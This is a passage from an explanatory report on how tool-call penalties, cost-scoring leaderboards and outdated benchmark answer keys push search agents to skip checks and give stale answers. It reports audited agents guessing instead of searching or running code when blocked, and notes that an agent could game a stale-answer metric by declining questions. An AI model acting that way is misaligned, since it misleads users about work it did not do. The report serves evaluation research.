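A milder version of this collapse appears in *ProMMSearchAgent*, by Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained a model to answer questions about pictures using text and image search. They compared several rewards on the same training data. One used an earlier system's penalty, which takes 10% off the correctness score if the agent uses any tool. Their own reward gives extra credit for using a tool on questions the untrained model couldn't answer from memory, and for not using one on the rest.

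The table shows two of the five test sets. LiveVQA consists of questions about news images. "Tool use" is the share of questions on which the agent made at least one tool call.

| Training reward | LiveVQA accuracy | LiveVQA tool use | MMSearch accuracy | MMSearch tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 100% | 58.5% | 100% |
| Correctness, with 10% off for using a tool | 29.1% | 88.4% | 48.2% | 91.2% |
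| Correctness, plus credit for any tool call | 31.2% | 100% | 46.8% | 100% |
| Correctness, plus credit for the right choice | 32.5% | 94.0% | 55.2% | 96.7% |

Yan, Wang and colleagues call the agent with the penalty "tool-shy". Its reward is otherwise the same as the correctness-only agent's, so comparing the two shows the penalty's effect. The penalty lowered both tool use and accuracy on all five test sets. On MMSearch, accuracy fell by 10.3 points while tool use fell by only 8.8, so besides searching less, the agent probably also got worse at using what it found. MMSearch has only 171 questions, so its figures are less certain.

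Rewarding any tool call didn't help either. The agent used tools on almost every question, whether or not they were useful, and was less accurate than the correctness-only agent on all five sets. Rewarding the right choice worked better, but on these two sets the correctness-only agent did about as well or better, although it searched every time.

These experiments come closest to testing current information with LiveVQA. A wrong answer there could be outdated, made up, or based on a misread picture, and the study doesn't separate these cases.

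### Expired answers still earn the reward

All these methods depend on a program that checks each answer against a stored reference. Often the documents the agent searches are stored too. According to Jayadas and colleagues, Search-R1, a widely copied 2025 method for training search agents, uses a frozen document collection and rewards only exact matches. Their own agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, as did those of Tang and colleagues. Yan, Wang and colleagues used a 2025 copy for text search during training. CARE-PO searches the live web but still grades against answers prepared in advance.

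Suppose a question is about who runs a company. Chen has replaced Garcia, but the stored answer is still Garcia, and the model also remembers Garcia. With a penalty of 0.1 for one search, the scores depend on which parts of the training setup are up to date.

| Training setup | Score for answering "Garcia" from memory | Score after one search |
|---|---|---|
| Old documents, old answer key | 1.0 | 0.9, for "Garcia" |
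| Live web, old answer key | 1.0 | −0.1, for "Chen" |
| Live web, current answer key | 0 | 0.9, for "Chen" |

Only the last setup trains the model to look the name up. With old documents, a search appears wasteful because it confirms what the model already knew. When agents search the live web but are graded against an old answer key, those that find the current name score lowest.

Methods that adjust the penalty to the question still have this problem. SAAS would class the question as needing no search, because the attempts without search match the answer key, and would then penalise every search. Chen and colleagues' method would treat the question as easy and apply the full penalty. ProMMSearchAgent would reward answering it without tools. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so if every attempt gives the stored answer, even a tiny penalty strongly pushes the agent towards relying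 on memory.

CARE-PO is less one-sided, because it also rewards evidence. But its evidence list comes from an earlier run, so a page naming Chen might not count. It also doubles the penalty for repeated calls, and it treats a call as a repeat if the tool and arguments are the same, even if the result is different. The traveller's four o'clock check on her flight would therefore count as a repeat. Training attempts are usually over quickly, so repeats are nearly always wasteful and the model has little chance to learn when they aren't.

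A reward based only on correctness uses the same outdated answer key, but when the retrieved documents are also old, retrieval and memory both score 1, so the model has no reason to prefer memory. The problem comes from combining an outdated key with a penalty for tool calls.

### What remains untested

None of these papers reports how often an agent gives stale answers before and after training. The claim that efficiency training makes stale answers more common is therefore an inference from how the rewards work, and there are reasons to doubt it.

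A model's memory can be newer than the answer key. A model trained on text from 2024 may remember the answer to a question as Chen, while a 2018 Wikipedia copy and its key both give Garcia. Training then pushes the model towards searching, but only because the search result matches the outdated key, rather than because it is current. Whether this effect is larger than the opposite push towards memory depends on how many training questions have changed answers and which version the model remembers. If nearly all the questions have settled answers, both effects may be small.

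Models might also learn to skip searches selectively. They already tend to be less confident about facts that can change, so a penalty could remove searches for capitals and founding dates while leaving those for prices and officeholders. Training on old documents doesn't by itself make an agent bad at live search. Yan, Wang and colleagues trained one version of an agent for a single pass on stored Wikipedia text and another with live Google results. The stored-text version was over 96% as accurate as the other.

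Malenfant's text game provides evidence on the other side. A tuned model relied on a pattern instead of making penalized queries, and it mostly failed once the pattern changed. An old answer key contains a similar pattern, because a confident memory that matches the key is marked correct even if the fact has since changed. But Malenfant tuned the model's instructions rather than its weights, so the result may not apply to training that changes the weights.

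A direct test would start from one open model and train several copies on the same questions with live search. Some copies would get a correctness-only reward, some a fixed penalty for tool calls, and some a design like HDPO or CARE-PO. For each reward, one copy would train with an old answer key and another with a newly updated one. Repeating each run a few times would show how much the results vary by chance.

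Researchers would then test the original model and every copy on questions that the model reliably answers from memory. The remembered answer would still be right for half of the questions and out of date for the rest. Before testing, the researchers would confirm that an ordinary search finds the new answers. They would record whether the agent searched and whether it gave the current answer, the old one or something else. With about 300 questions about changed facts for each copy, the test would detect a rise in stale answers from 20% to 30% about four times in five.

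If the inference is right, copies trained with a penalty and an old answer key should give more stale answers than copies trained only for correctness, and using an up-to-date key should remove most of the difference. If the penalty reduces searches only where the remembered answer is still right, the model has learned to skip unnecessary searches. If stale answers increase just as much with the current key, the cause is probably that the penalty is too high, not that the key is old.

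## Leaderboards that score cost as well as accuracy

Public leaderboards give developers another reason to cut tool calls. They rank agents on a shared set of tasks, and many now report what each agent costs to run as well as how often it is right. Reporting cost exposes a lot of waste, but it also makes an agent look worse for running a check that costs money and doesn't change any graded answer.

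### Why cost entered the rankings

A language model's output varies between runs, so a developer can often raise an agent's accuracy just by rerunning it until something works. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) gives the example of AlphaCode, a programming system whose success rate rose from near zero with one attempt per problem to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

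Kapoor and colleagues then reran three elaborate agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval and compared them with much simpler methods. The elaborate agents run their code and, if it fails, debug it, explore alternatives or reflect on the mistake. One of the simpler methods, "warming", calls the model up to five times, making the output a little more random each time, and stops when the code passes the example tests.

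Warming was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent, with no statistically significant difference. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that evaluations should control for cost even when money is no concern, because otherwise a higher score may only reflect more attempts.

They also tuned agents for both accuracy and cost on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia documents. This cut running costs by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B, at similar accuracy. An agent succeeded in this test only if it retrieved all the documents it needed, so the tuning could not save money by skipping retrieval, as it could on a leaderboard that grades only final answers.

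### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Many of the same researchers then built a leaderboard around this idea. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. The leaderboard (HAL) plots accuracy against cost and highlights the agents on the Pareto frontier. An agent is off the frontier, or "dominated", if another is at least as accurate, costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two measures. The most expensive model reached the frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks.

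The table shows three pairs of agents from Princeton University's *HAL* site.

| Benchmark | Agent | Accuracy | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (web tasks) | GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold | 42.3% | $171.07 |
| Online Mind2Web | Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use | 40.0% | $1,577.26 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | o3 with tools | 9.2% | $111.11 |
| SciCode | o4-mini, "zero-shot" | 9.2% | $1.74 |
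| AssistantBench (web research) | o3 with Browser-Use | 38.8% | $15.15 |
| AssistantBench | GPT-5 with Browser-Use | 35.2% | $41.69 |

On SciCode, the agent with tools cost 64 times as much as the zero-shot one and scored no higher. This comparison is useful when the right answers don't change. As of November 2026, the HAL team had paused adding new models so it could work on measuring reliability, and the top agents on its site all used models from 2025.

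Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, reanalysed HAL's records for seven benchmarks. They compared each agent on the frontier with the next more expensive one, and in 27 of 35 comparisons the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. On 48 programming tasks, even a 14.6-point gap between a $34.16 run and the $170.78 leader was not statistically significant. They also found errors in the costs. One published figure was $489.29, but the cost was $41.76 after they accounted for prompt caching.

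Developers can easily discard useful checks when tests are this small. With the paired test that Srinivasan and Menzies used, a significant difference between two agents requires them to differ on at least six tasks, all in the same agent's favour, which is 12.5 points on 48 tasks. A developer who removes a check that adds four points of accuracy will therefore see a clear saving and a loss that looks like noise.

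### Ways of combining cost with accuracy

Some leaderboards show cost but leave it out of the ranking. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) ranks agents by accuracy and lists cost in a separate column. Its top agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 464 of 555 tasks for about $16, and Claude Opus 5 passed 459 for $191. Arena, a site that ranks agents using feedback from real sessions, calculates the cost of each session but does not use it in the ranking. On either leaderboard, an extra check that doesn't change an agent's answer would not lower its rank. On Arena, though, a stale answer counts against an agent only if the user notices and reacts.

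*AstaBench* (2025), a suite of scientific research tasks, plots a cost-accuracy frontier, as HAL does. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) reports a ratio instead, the number of tokens used per correct answer. A check that adds 10% to an agent's token use worsens this ratio unless it produces at least 10% more correct answers.

A weighted sum combines success and cost into one score by subtracting a fixed number of points for each dollar spent. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, tried this on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first until the penalty reached 5.14 points per dollar, when o4-mini overtook it. Claude is therefore the better choice of the two if a completed task is worth more than about $19.50, and o4-mini is better if it is worth less. Huang recommends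 reporting cost separately, because a combined score hides this choice. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) also warns that weighting the parts of that test by token cost would favour the part whose results depended most on the prompt.

A leaderboard can also limit how many actions an agent takes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stops an agent after five times as many actions as the median person needs to finish a level. A limit alone wouldn't penalize extra checks made within it, but this benchmark also scores agents on how few actions they take.

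Borthwick (2026), in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, used a softer cost limit to develop agents for AstaBench automatically. An agent loses points only if its average cost exceeds a target, and it loses more the further it goes over. The model that wrote one of the agents stated that "Cost is not a constraint; accuracy is the only lever", and listed verification among the things it could afford. This kind of budget allows checks, but still rewards only those that raise the score.

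The reverse arrangement sets a minimum quality and minimises cost. *ParetoSaddler* (2026), a study of automatic scaffold tuning, includes this setting. If the quality measure can't detect stale answers, removing the checks that prevent them is an obvious way to reduce cost.

### How many points a call is worth

Ye and colleagues, who developed the CARE-PO training method, also summarise each agent's results in a single score called hypervolume:

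success rate × (1 − average calls/20)

The 20 is the maximum number of calls allowed. Suppose an agent makes six calls per question, two of them for verification, and succeeds on 50% of questions. Without the two verification calls, it succeeds on 46%. The table shows its score with the limit of 20 and with two higher limits.

| Agent | Success rate | Calls | Score, limit 20 | Score, limit 30 | Score, limit 100 |
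|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With verification | 50% | 6 | 0.350 | 0.400 | 0.470 |
| Without verification | 46% | 4 | 0.368 | 0.399 | 0.442 |

With a limit of 20, the agent scores higher without its checks, even though it gets four more questions in every hundred wrong. Its success rate without them could drop by up to 6.25 percentage points before its score fell below 0.350. Once the limit exceeds 29, the agent scores higher with its checks, so this seemingly technical setting determines whether verification improves the score.

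In general, saving one call is worth as much as raising the success rate by

success rate/(20 − calls).

That is 3.6 points for the agent with verification. Ye and colleagues calculate 2.4 points for their own 9-billion-parameter model at low effort. If a wrong answer costs the user $5, 2.4 points are worth 12 cents. A first search costs about 7.5 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.6 cents on Gemini 4 Argon, so the score's penalty for a call is more than either search costs.

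Ye and colleagues based their main conclusions on success and calls separately, and they did not use hypervolume to choose which version of a model to keep. Their method also came first at each model size with limits of 30, 50 and 100. The example does not show a fault in their results, only what could happen if a leaderboard ranked agents by hypervolume.

A frontier chart has no such exchange rate, but a check that changes no graded answer still adds cost without improving accuracy. One of Ye and colleagues' test questions asks for a figure from the record of a trial. At low effort, their 27-billion-parameter model answered correctly after three calls. At high effort, it made seven calls and gave the same answer. Two of the four extra calls checked the trial's identifier, and the other two checked the figure. If every question went this way, the low-effort version would be as accurate as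 the high-effort one at a lower cost.

Cost charts may also undervalue higher reasoning effort. In 21 of 36 comparisons on HAL, higher effort didn't improve accuracy, so it would look wasteful on a cost chart. But in Phukan and colleagues' experiment, higher effort led several models to search for deaths that the user hadn't mentioned. A developer who chose low effort based on the chart could lose those searches without seeing any drop in the score.

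### Which extra work pays

Simhadri's study, presented at a student workshop of the 2026 ACL language-technology conference, compared four ways of improving an agent that makes a single attempt at each question. All used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Simhadri ran each three times.

- **Self-correction** makes up to seven full attempts, with a critique and a new plan after each failure.
- **Review** rereads one finished attempt and may rewrite the answer, but makes no new tool calls.
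- **Voting** takes the most common answer from three attempts.
- **Synthesis** has the model write a final answer from three attempts.

The agent could search Wikipedia on HotpotQA and on FEVER, where the task is to judge whether evidence supports a claim. GSM8K consists of maths problems and needs only a calculator. The table shows the change in accuracy from the single attempt, in percentage points, and the number of tokens as a multiple of the single attempt's.

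| Strategy | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 38.3% | 62.2% | 75.7% |
| Self-correction | +7.7, 5.08 times | +16.2, 5.34 times | +9.0, 1.53 times |
| Review | +0.9, 1.35 times | +1.5, 1.71 times | +10.2, 1.28 times |
| Voting | +6.1, 3.04 times | +1.1, 3.07 times | +3.5, 3.07 times |
| Synthesis | +4.4, 3.86 times | +4.5, 4.29 times | +12.0, 3.75 times |

Extra work used many more tokens on the two sets that needed lookups, because each new attempt repeated the searches and reread the results. Self-correction used about 486,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer on HotpotQA and 94,000 on FEVER, which comes to 49 cents and 9 cents at $1 per million tokens. Either price is worth paying for a user who loses $5 from a wrong answer, even though a cost chart shows self-correction as the most expensive option on both sets.

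However, Simhadri stopped the retries as soon as an answer matched the reference. An agent in real use can't do that, so its accuracy would be lower than in these results and its cost would be different. If a fact had changed since the reference answer was written, this rule would also make an agent that found the current answer keep trying until it gave the old one or ran out of attempts.

Review was the cheapest strategy on all three sets and worked very well for maths. But it uses only what the agent has already retrieved, so it can't detect that a fact has since changed. A developer who chose a checking strategy based on the maths results would get no protection against stale information.

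### What audits of agents' work have found

Final scores don't show whether an agent looked anything up, so the HAL team also had a language model examine 1,634 records of agents at work. On AssistantBench, agents that checked key results against a second, independent source succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 55% for those that did not. Across the three benchmarks in this analysis, agents that verified their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Easier tasks may partly explain this difference, since they leave more opportunity to check. Still, the difference suggests that many checks improve scores even against a fixed answer key, so scoring cost would not eliminate all checking.

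The audit also found agents skipping work they should have done. When a review website blocked o4-mini, the model answered from "external knowledge" without retrieving anything. On a benchmark where agents must reproduce published research, it guessed results instead of running the code. Some agents on AssistantBench raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the required search. Claude Opus 4.1, by contrast, lost accuracy because it was too literal in following the instruction not to guess.

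In a September 2025 post on Princeton University's site, HAL researcher Peter Kirgis noted that GPT-5 guessed less often than o3 on AssistantBench and had higher precision. o3 still ranks first on that benchmark, at little more than a third of GPT-5's cost. Guessing may have helped o3, but the figures don't prove that.

Borthwick's work includes the clearest case of an agent gaining a place on the frontier by skipping a check. The agent costs $0.002 per problem on AstaBench's data-science programming test and scores 0.737. During development, the system tried having this agent run its code before submitting it, but rejected the step at that budget. Another agent, which costs $0.037 per problem, runs programs from three models, compares their output, and scores 0.853. The cheaper agent may still suit someone who will test the code anyway.

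Which steps developers cut from an agent depends on which costs the leaderboard counts. AstaBench counts the cost of an agent's model calls but not of its searches. One of Borthwick's agents for finding scientific papers makes only two calls to a cheap model and uses free search tools for all the work in between. A leaderboard that counted the cost of each search could push developers to make the same system search less and rely more on the model.

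None of these cases involves outdated information, and the HAL team's published audit criteria don't cover it. But HAL releases full records of its runs, so researchers could count how often each agent looked up facts that may have changed.

### Adding a stale-answer rate

Supporters of cost reporting can reply that the accuracy measure is at fault. If a leaderboard hid cost, an agent that checked its facts would still only tie with one that didn't, unless the checks changed graded answers. Hiding cost would also make agents like LATS look competitive again. *AI Agents That Matter* itself criticises benchmarks that let agents score well by taking shortcuts.

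The reply is right about the source of the problem, but showing cost still adds pressure to remove harmless checks, because their added cost can push an agent off the cost-accuracy frontier. Developers have little reason to remove such checks when cost is hidden.

A leaderboard could keep reporting cost and add a stale-answer rate. Of the questions whose answers have changed, this would be the share for which an agent gives the old answer. Suppose three hypothetical agents are equally accurate on questions whose answers have not changed.

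| Agent | Accuracy on unchanged questions | Cost per question | Stale-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks facts that may have changed | 70% | 20 cents | 10% |
| Rarely checks | 70% | 8 cents | 60% |
| Repeats searches that don't help | 70% | 40 cents | 60% |

If a leaderboard charts only accuracy and cost, the agent that rarely checks for fresh information is the only one on the Pareto frontier. Adding the stale-answer rate as a third measure puts the agent that checks on the frontier too. The agent that repeats its searches stays off the frontier, so the leaderboard still penalizes wasted searches.

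A buyer could then choose between the two on the frontier. Checking costs 12 cents more per question and prevents a stale answer on half of the questions whose answers have changed. If each stale answer costs the buyer $5, checking saves money when more than 4.8% of the buyer's questions have answers that have changed. A travel company might well exceed that share, while a history tutor probably would not. No single ranking would suit both, which supports Huang's advice to keep the measures separate.

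An agent could game the new rate by declining every question about something that might have changed, which would avoid stale answers. The leaderboard would therefore also need to report how often the agent gives the current answer. An agent that searched before every answer would do well on both measures, but the leaderboard would show its higher cost.

Most existing tests are also too small to measure how often agents rely on stale information. If 5% of the answers in a 165-question test had changed, only about eight questions could be used, and one agent would have to beat another on at least six of them for a statistically significant result. With 200 changed questions, six would be only 3% of the total. Someone also has to notice each change and update the answer key.

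## Why fixed test sets do not penalise outdated answers

Many benchmarks use a fixed test set, whose questions and answer key do not change after release. Such a test can fail to penalise outdated answers because its key is out of date, its writers left out every fact that changes, it runs on a frozen collection of pages, or newer models learned its answers in training.

### Answer keys that expire

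Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the correct answers to 80 of them have changed since the answer key was written. An agent that never looks anything up, but whose knowledge dates from when the key was written, scores 100%. An agent that looks up every question and gives the correct current answer scores 92%, because the grader marks the 80 changed answers wrong. If the key were updated, the first agent would score 92% and the second 100%.

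The agent that relies on memory could get 79 of the unchanged questions wrong and still rank higher, with a score of 92.1%. On a leaderboard that also charts cost, it would do better on both score and cost.

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measures how many answers have expired in five well-known question sets. For example, the answer key for one of them, SelfAware, gives China as the world's most populous country, but India has since overtaken it. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. In July 2025, they searched the web for the current answers and compared them with the keys. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

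| Question set | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Share of those with an expired answer | Expired share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The BoolQ figure is doubtful. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, so even random answers would disagree with the key only half the time. The expiry rates for BoolQ and Natural Questions also match, to two decimal places, the accuracy that the paper's appendix gives for one model on the same sets, which suggests a copying error. The other three rates are rough too, because human reviewers judged only about 90% of a sample of the search results accurate. Some of the "expired" answers are therefore probably search errors.

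An outdated answer key can noticeably lower a model's score. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 23% of TruthfulQA's time-sensitive questions, or about 4.5% of the whole test.

GPT-4o-mini had no search tool here, so the answers that lost those marks came from memory. In 70% of the comparisons between a model and a question set, the model's answers matched current facts more often than they matched the answer key. An old key therefore favours remembered information only if it is about as old as the key, and penalises newer information whether the agent remembered it or looked it up.

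How quickly an answer key goes out of date depends on the subject. In *LiveSearch*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recomputed the answers to a set of financial questions on three consecutive days, and 70% of them changed. A key was wrong for most questions within a day, even when the grader allowed for small numerical differences. They had excluded data that never changes, so these rates apply to fast-moving figures such as share prices, not to finance questions in general.

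Researchers still rely on the older test sets. Natural Questions and TruthfulQA each gained more than 1,000 citations in 2024, according to Jiang and colleagues. The OTC-PO training method cut an agent's searches on Natural Questions with almost no loss of accuracy. If some answers in the Natural Questions key were out of date, that result could not show whether the skipped searches would have found newer ones.

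### Questions chosen because their answers stay the same

Test writers often leave out facts that change, because they know answer keys go out of date. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, has an explicit rule against such facts. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, which had to name a season because a new one could change the answer. Writers weren't allowed to just add "as of 2023", because Wei and colleagues thought this would make the questions contrived.

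ChatGPT screened the draft questions for answers that could change. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer and judged whether the answer would stay the same over time. Wei and colleagues removed any question that failed. They estimate that about 3% of the remaining questions have faults, most commonly ambiguous wording, conflicting sources or more than one right answer.

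Other test builders have similar rules. *WideSearch* (2025), a test of broad information gathering, requires answers that are "static over time". *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) used a language model to rewrite questions that didn't meet this standard, turning a question about a company's current chief executive into one about its chief executive in 2015. The rewritten question has a permanent answer, but it no longer tests whether an agent would check if the chief executive had changed.

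*AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents grade other agents' work, leaves out highly time-sensitive tasks such as shopping and travel because their prices, ratings and web addresses change too quickly to reproduce. Outdated answers on these subjects can easily cost a user money.

Even *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which uses facts from the 90 days before its construction, excludes any question whose answer might change during that period. The paper's examples are box-office totals, league standings and chart positions.

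If the 1,000-question test had excluded the 80 facts that later changed, both agents would score 100% on the remaining 920 questions. The agent that looks everything up would spend $9.20 on searches, at a cent each, without scoring any higher than the other. Excluding those facts would stop the test from unfairly penalising current answers, but it still wouldn't penalise stale ones.

Using questions with fixed answers makes sense for SimpleQA, which measures what a model knows and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. Changing answers would make the scores harder to interpret. But a test like this causes problems when developers use it to decide how often an agent should search.

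### Frozen collections and dated snapshots

Repeatable tests of search agents often use a frozen set of documents. BrowseComp, a widely used test of web research, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find. Agents originally answered them using the live web. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *BrowseComp-Plus* that this makes fair comparison difficult, because the web and the search engines keep changing and researchers can't see how the engines choose their results.

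To build a frozen version, Chen, Ma and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model find pages supporting each known answer. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing evidence. Only 830 questions remained, partly because o3 cited some pages that didn't exist or that the researchers' software couldn't copy. The researchers also added misleading pages on related subjects, which brought the collection to 100,195 documents.

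With a frozen collection, researchers can change one part of an agent at a time. With GPT-5, switching from keyword search to a newer method raised accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and slightly reduced the number of searches. On the live web, pages changing between the two runs could have caused part of the difference. *UniACE* (2026) moved BrowseComp to a local copy for a similar reason, noting that online sources can change, move or disappear, which makes comparisons over time unfair.

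The drawback is that nothing in the collection can change. The change rate λ in the break-even formula is therefore zero, so repeating a search is never worthwhile, however old the first result is. If the pages and the answer key in the 1,000-question example have the same date, an agent that searches finds the old answers to all 80 questions whose answers have changed, so it scores 100%, the same as the agent that never searches.

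Fixed test sets can use document collections that are years old. *CORE*, a paper from November 2026, tested search agents on BrowseComp-Plus and on 232 questions with a copy of Wikipedia from November 1, 2023. A current model's training data may include information more than two years newer than anything in that copy.

Old documents can also draw a model away from newer knowledge. Each BoolQ question comes with a short passage. When Jiang and colleagues left out the passages, a small Qwen model's answers matched current information slightly more often than they matched the answer key, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passages included, the answers matched the key more often, by 12.2 points. Both figures depend on the same imperfect web searches, but search errors are less likely to explain the shift between them.

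Using old pages is easier to justify in forecasting tests. Researchers often test forecasts on events that have already happened, because waiting for new ones can take months or years. The agent must not see pages written after the outcome, so researchers commonly restrict its searches with a search engine's date filter.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found that search engines' date filters often let through later information. They used 393 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and set each filter to the date when the question opened. A language model judged how much of the answer each retrieved page revealed. For 41% of the questions, Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo did so for 55%.

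El Lahib and colleagues used 93 of these questions to measure the effect with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.242 when given pages that contained no later information and 0.108 when given pages that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it.

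Much of the later information came from pages that their owners had updated. One missile-tracking page, first published in 2017, included launches up to 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. An agent that relied on the dates on such pages would misjudge the age of its information by years.

Current search rankings can also reveal events that happened after the pages were written. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. The top results were about American politics, although the date had no strong political meaning until the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

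Dated snapshots avoid most of these leaks. In November 2026 the search company Perplexity launched Time Machine, which lets developers choose a cutoff date up to 365 days back. The agent receives copies of pages saved on or before that date, according to the Russian news report *Perplexity научила ИИ искать в интернете* (2026).

Perplexity tested Time Machine on past questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. *Freezing Search, Agent Discovery, and Data Retention* (AI in Testing Daily, 2026) reports that agents scored 0.94 with live search and 0.77 with Time Machine. Live search scored higher because agents could look up the outcomes online instead of forecasting them, so the lower score is the better measure of forecasting ability. Perplexity also reported that less than 0.5% of the content came from after the cutoff, though it measured this with its own automatic checks.

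The same tool is much less suitable for testing whether an agent keeps up with changes, because the agent sees nothing from after the cutoff date. AI in Testing Daily recommends running the same check on the live web and comparing the results.

Developers could also use two snapshots to test for stale answers. An agent would answer a question from the March pages, keep its answer in context, and then get the same question with the September pages available. If the answer had changed and the agent repeated the March one without searching, it would have taken the shortcut.

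### Answers that later models already know

A fixed test also gets easier as models learn more. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), from Scale AI, describes two ways a test can leak. A model may have seen the test's questions and answers during training, or an agent may find them online while taking the test. *OracleProto* (2026) mentions a published set of past forecasting questions whose makers warn that newer models may already know the outcomes.

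*LiveBrowseComp* argues more broadly that a model that has learned enough about the world can answer many of a test's questions without having seen the test. The researchers gave six models BrowseComp and three other difficult tests closed-book, and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. On average across the models and tests, the models solved 38.9% of the questions. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, which is meant to require long searches. Some of the correct attempts were lucky guesses, so these figures overstate how many answers the models could reliably recall.

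The researchers then gave the models a search tool for the BrowseComp-Plus collection but removed every document that supported a correct answer. The table compares the results with closed-book scores.

| Model | Solved closed-book | Solved with search, supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
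| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a search tool that couldn't find the answer than with no tool at all. The paper concludes that agents mainly use search to confirm their own guesses, and struggle when they find no confirmation.

The instructions may explain part of the fall. The closed-book prompt had instructions to make a best educated guess when uncertain. The standard search prompt had instructions to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation, so some agents may have held back a correct answer because they couldn't support it. In ordinary use, it can be wise to drop a remembered answer that no source confirms, since the answer may be out of date. Here the facts in the questions were fixed, so dropping a remembered answer could only lower the score.

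The researchers traced the key information in each of the agents' queries back to where it first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries drew on the model's own reasoning rather than on a search result. In later rounds, the share exceeded 60%. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

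An agent can reasonably start from a guess, as every verification call does, but an outdated guess can lead it to outdated pages. An agent that searches for a former chief executive by name will find many pages that describe her as the chief executive. The study didn't test this, but it shows how often agents search in a way that would allow it.

### A test built from recent facts

LiveBrowseComp is designed to keep models from relying on memory. It has 335 questions based on records of world news, films and television, video games, software security flaws, sports and earthquakes. Every question depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. The benchmark excludes widely reported events because models can learn about them soon after they happen.

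One sample question describes a short art film about diaspora and the search for home, whose director also plays the lead. The only clue to one of its two production companies is that it shares its name with a budgeting method from the 1970s. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, released in March 2026.

Checkers searched for older pages that could replace the recent evidence, and discarded any question they could answer from those pages. Three people also tried each question, and the builders dropped it if anyone solved it within 30 minutes.

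All 11 models in the main test scored below 2% without tools. With search, their average scores ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 percentage points, but its results table shows drops from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with nine of the 11 models losing at least 25.

The new questions don't seem to be harder to research. People who had not helped write them solved 31%, compared with 30% of BrowseComp questions, and took about as long. The models probably scored lower mostly because they could no longer rely on memory. But all the agents used one search service, so poor coverage of recent, obscure pages could also have contributed.

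The models' ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp, while GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only 11 models, that difference could easily be due to chance.

These results are good evidence that a high score on an older search test partly reflects what the model memorised. Developers who use such a test to decide how much an agent should search will underestimate the value of searching for facts the model hasn't learned.

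The results don't show how often agents give stale answers. A question about a film that nobody had heard of before March 2026 had no earlier correct answer, so a wrong answer to it can't be stale. On BrowseComp the facts don't change, so no correct answer can go stale. An agent could do well on both tests by searching only when it has no answer in memory, without ever checking the answers it remembers. Phukan and colleagues found this failure when agents recommended people who had died.

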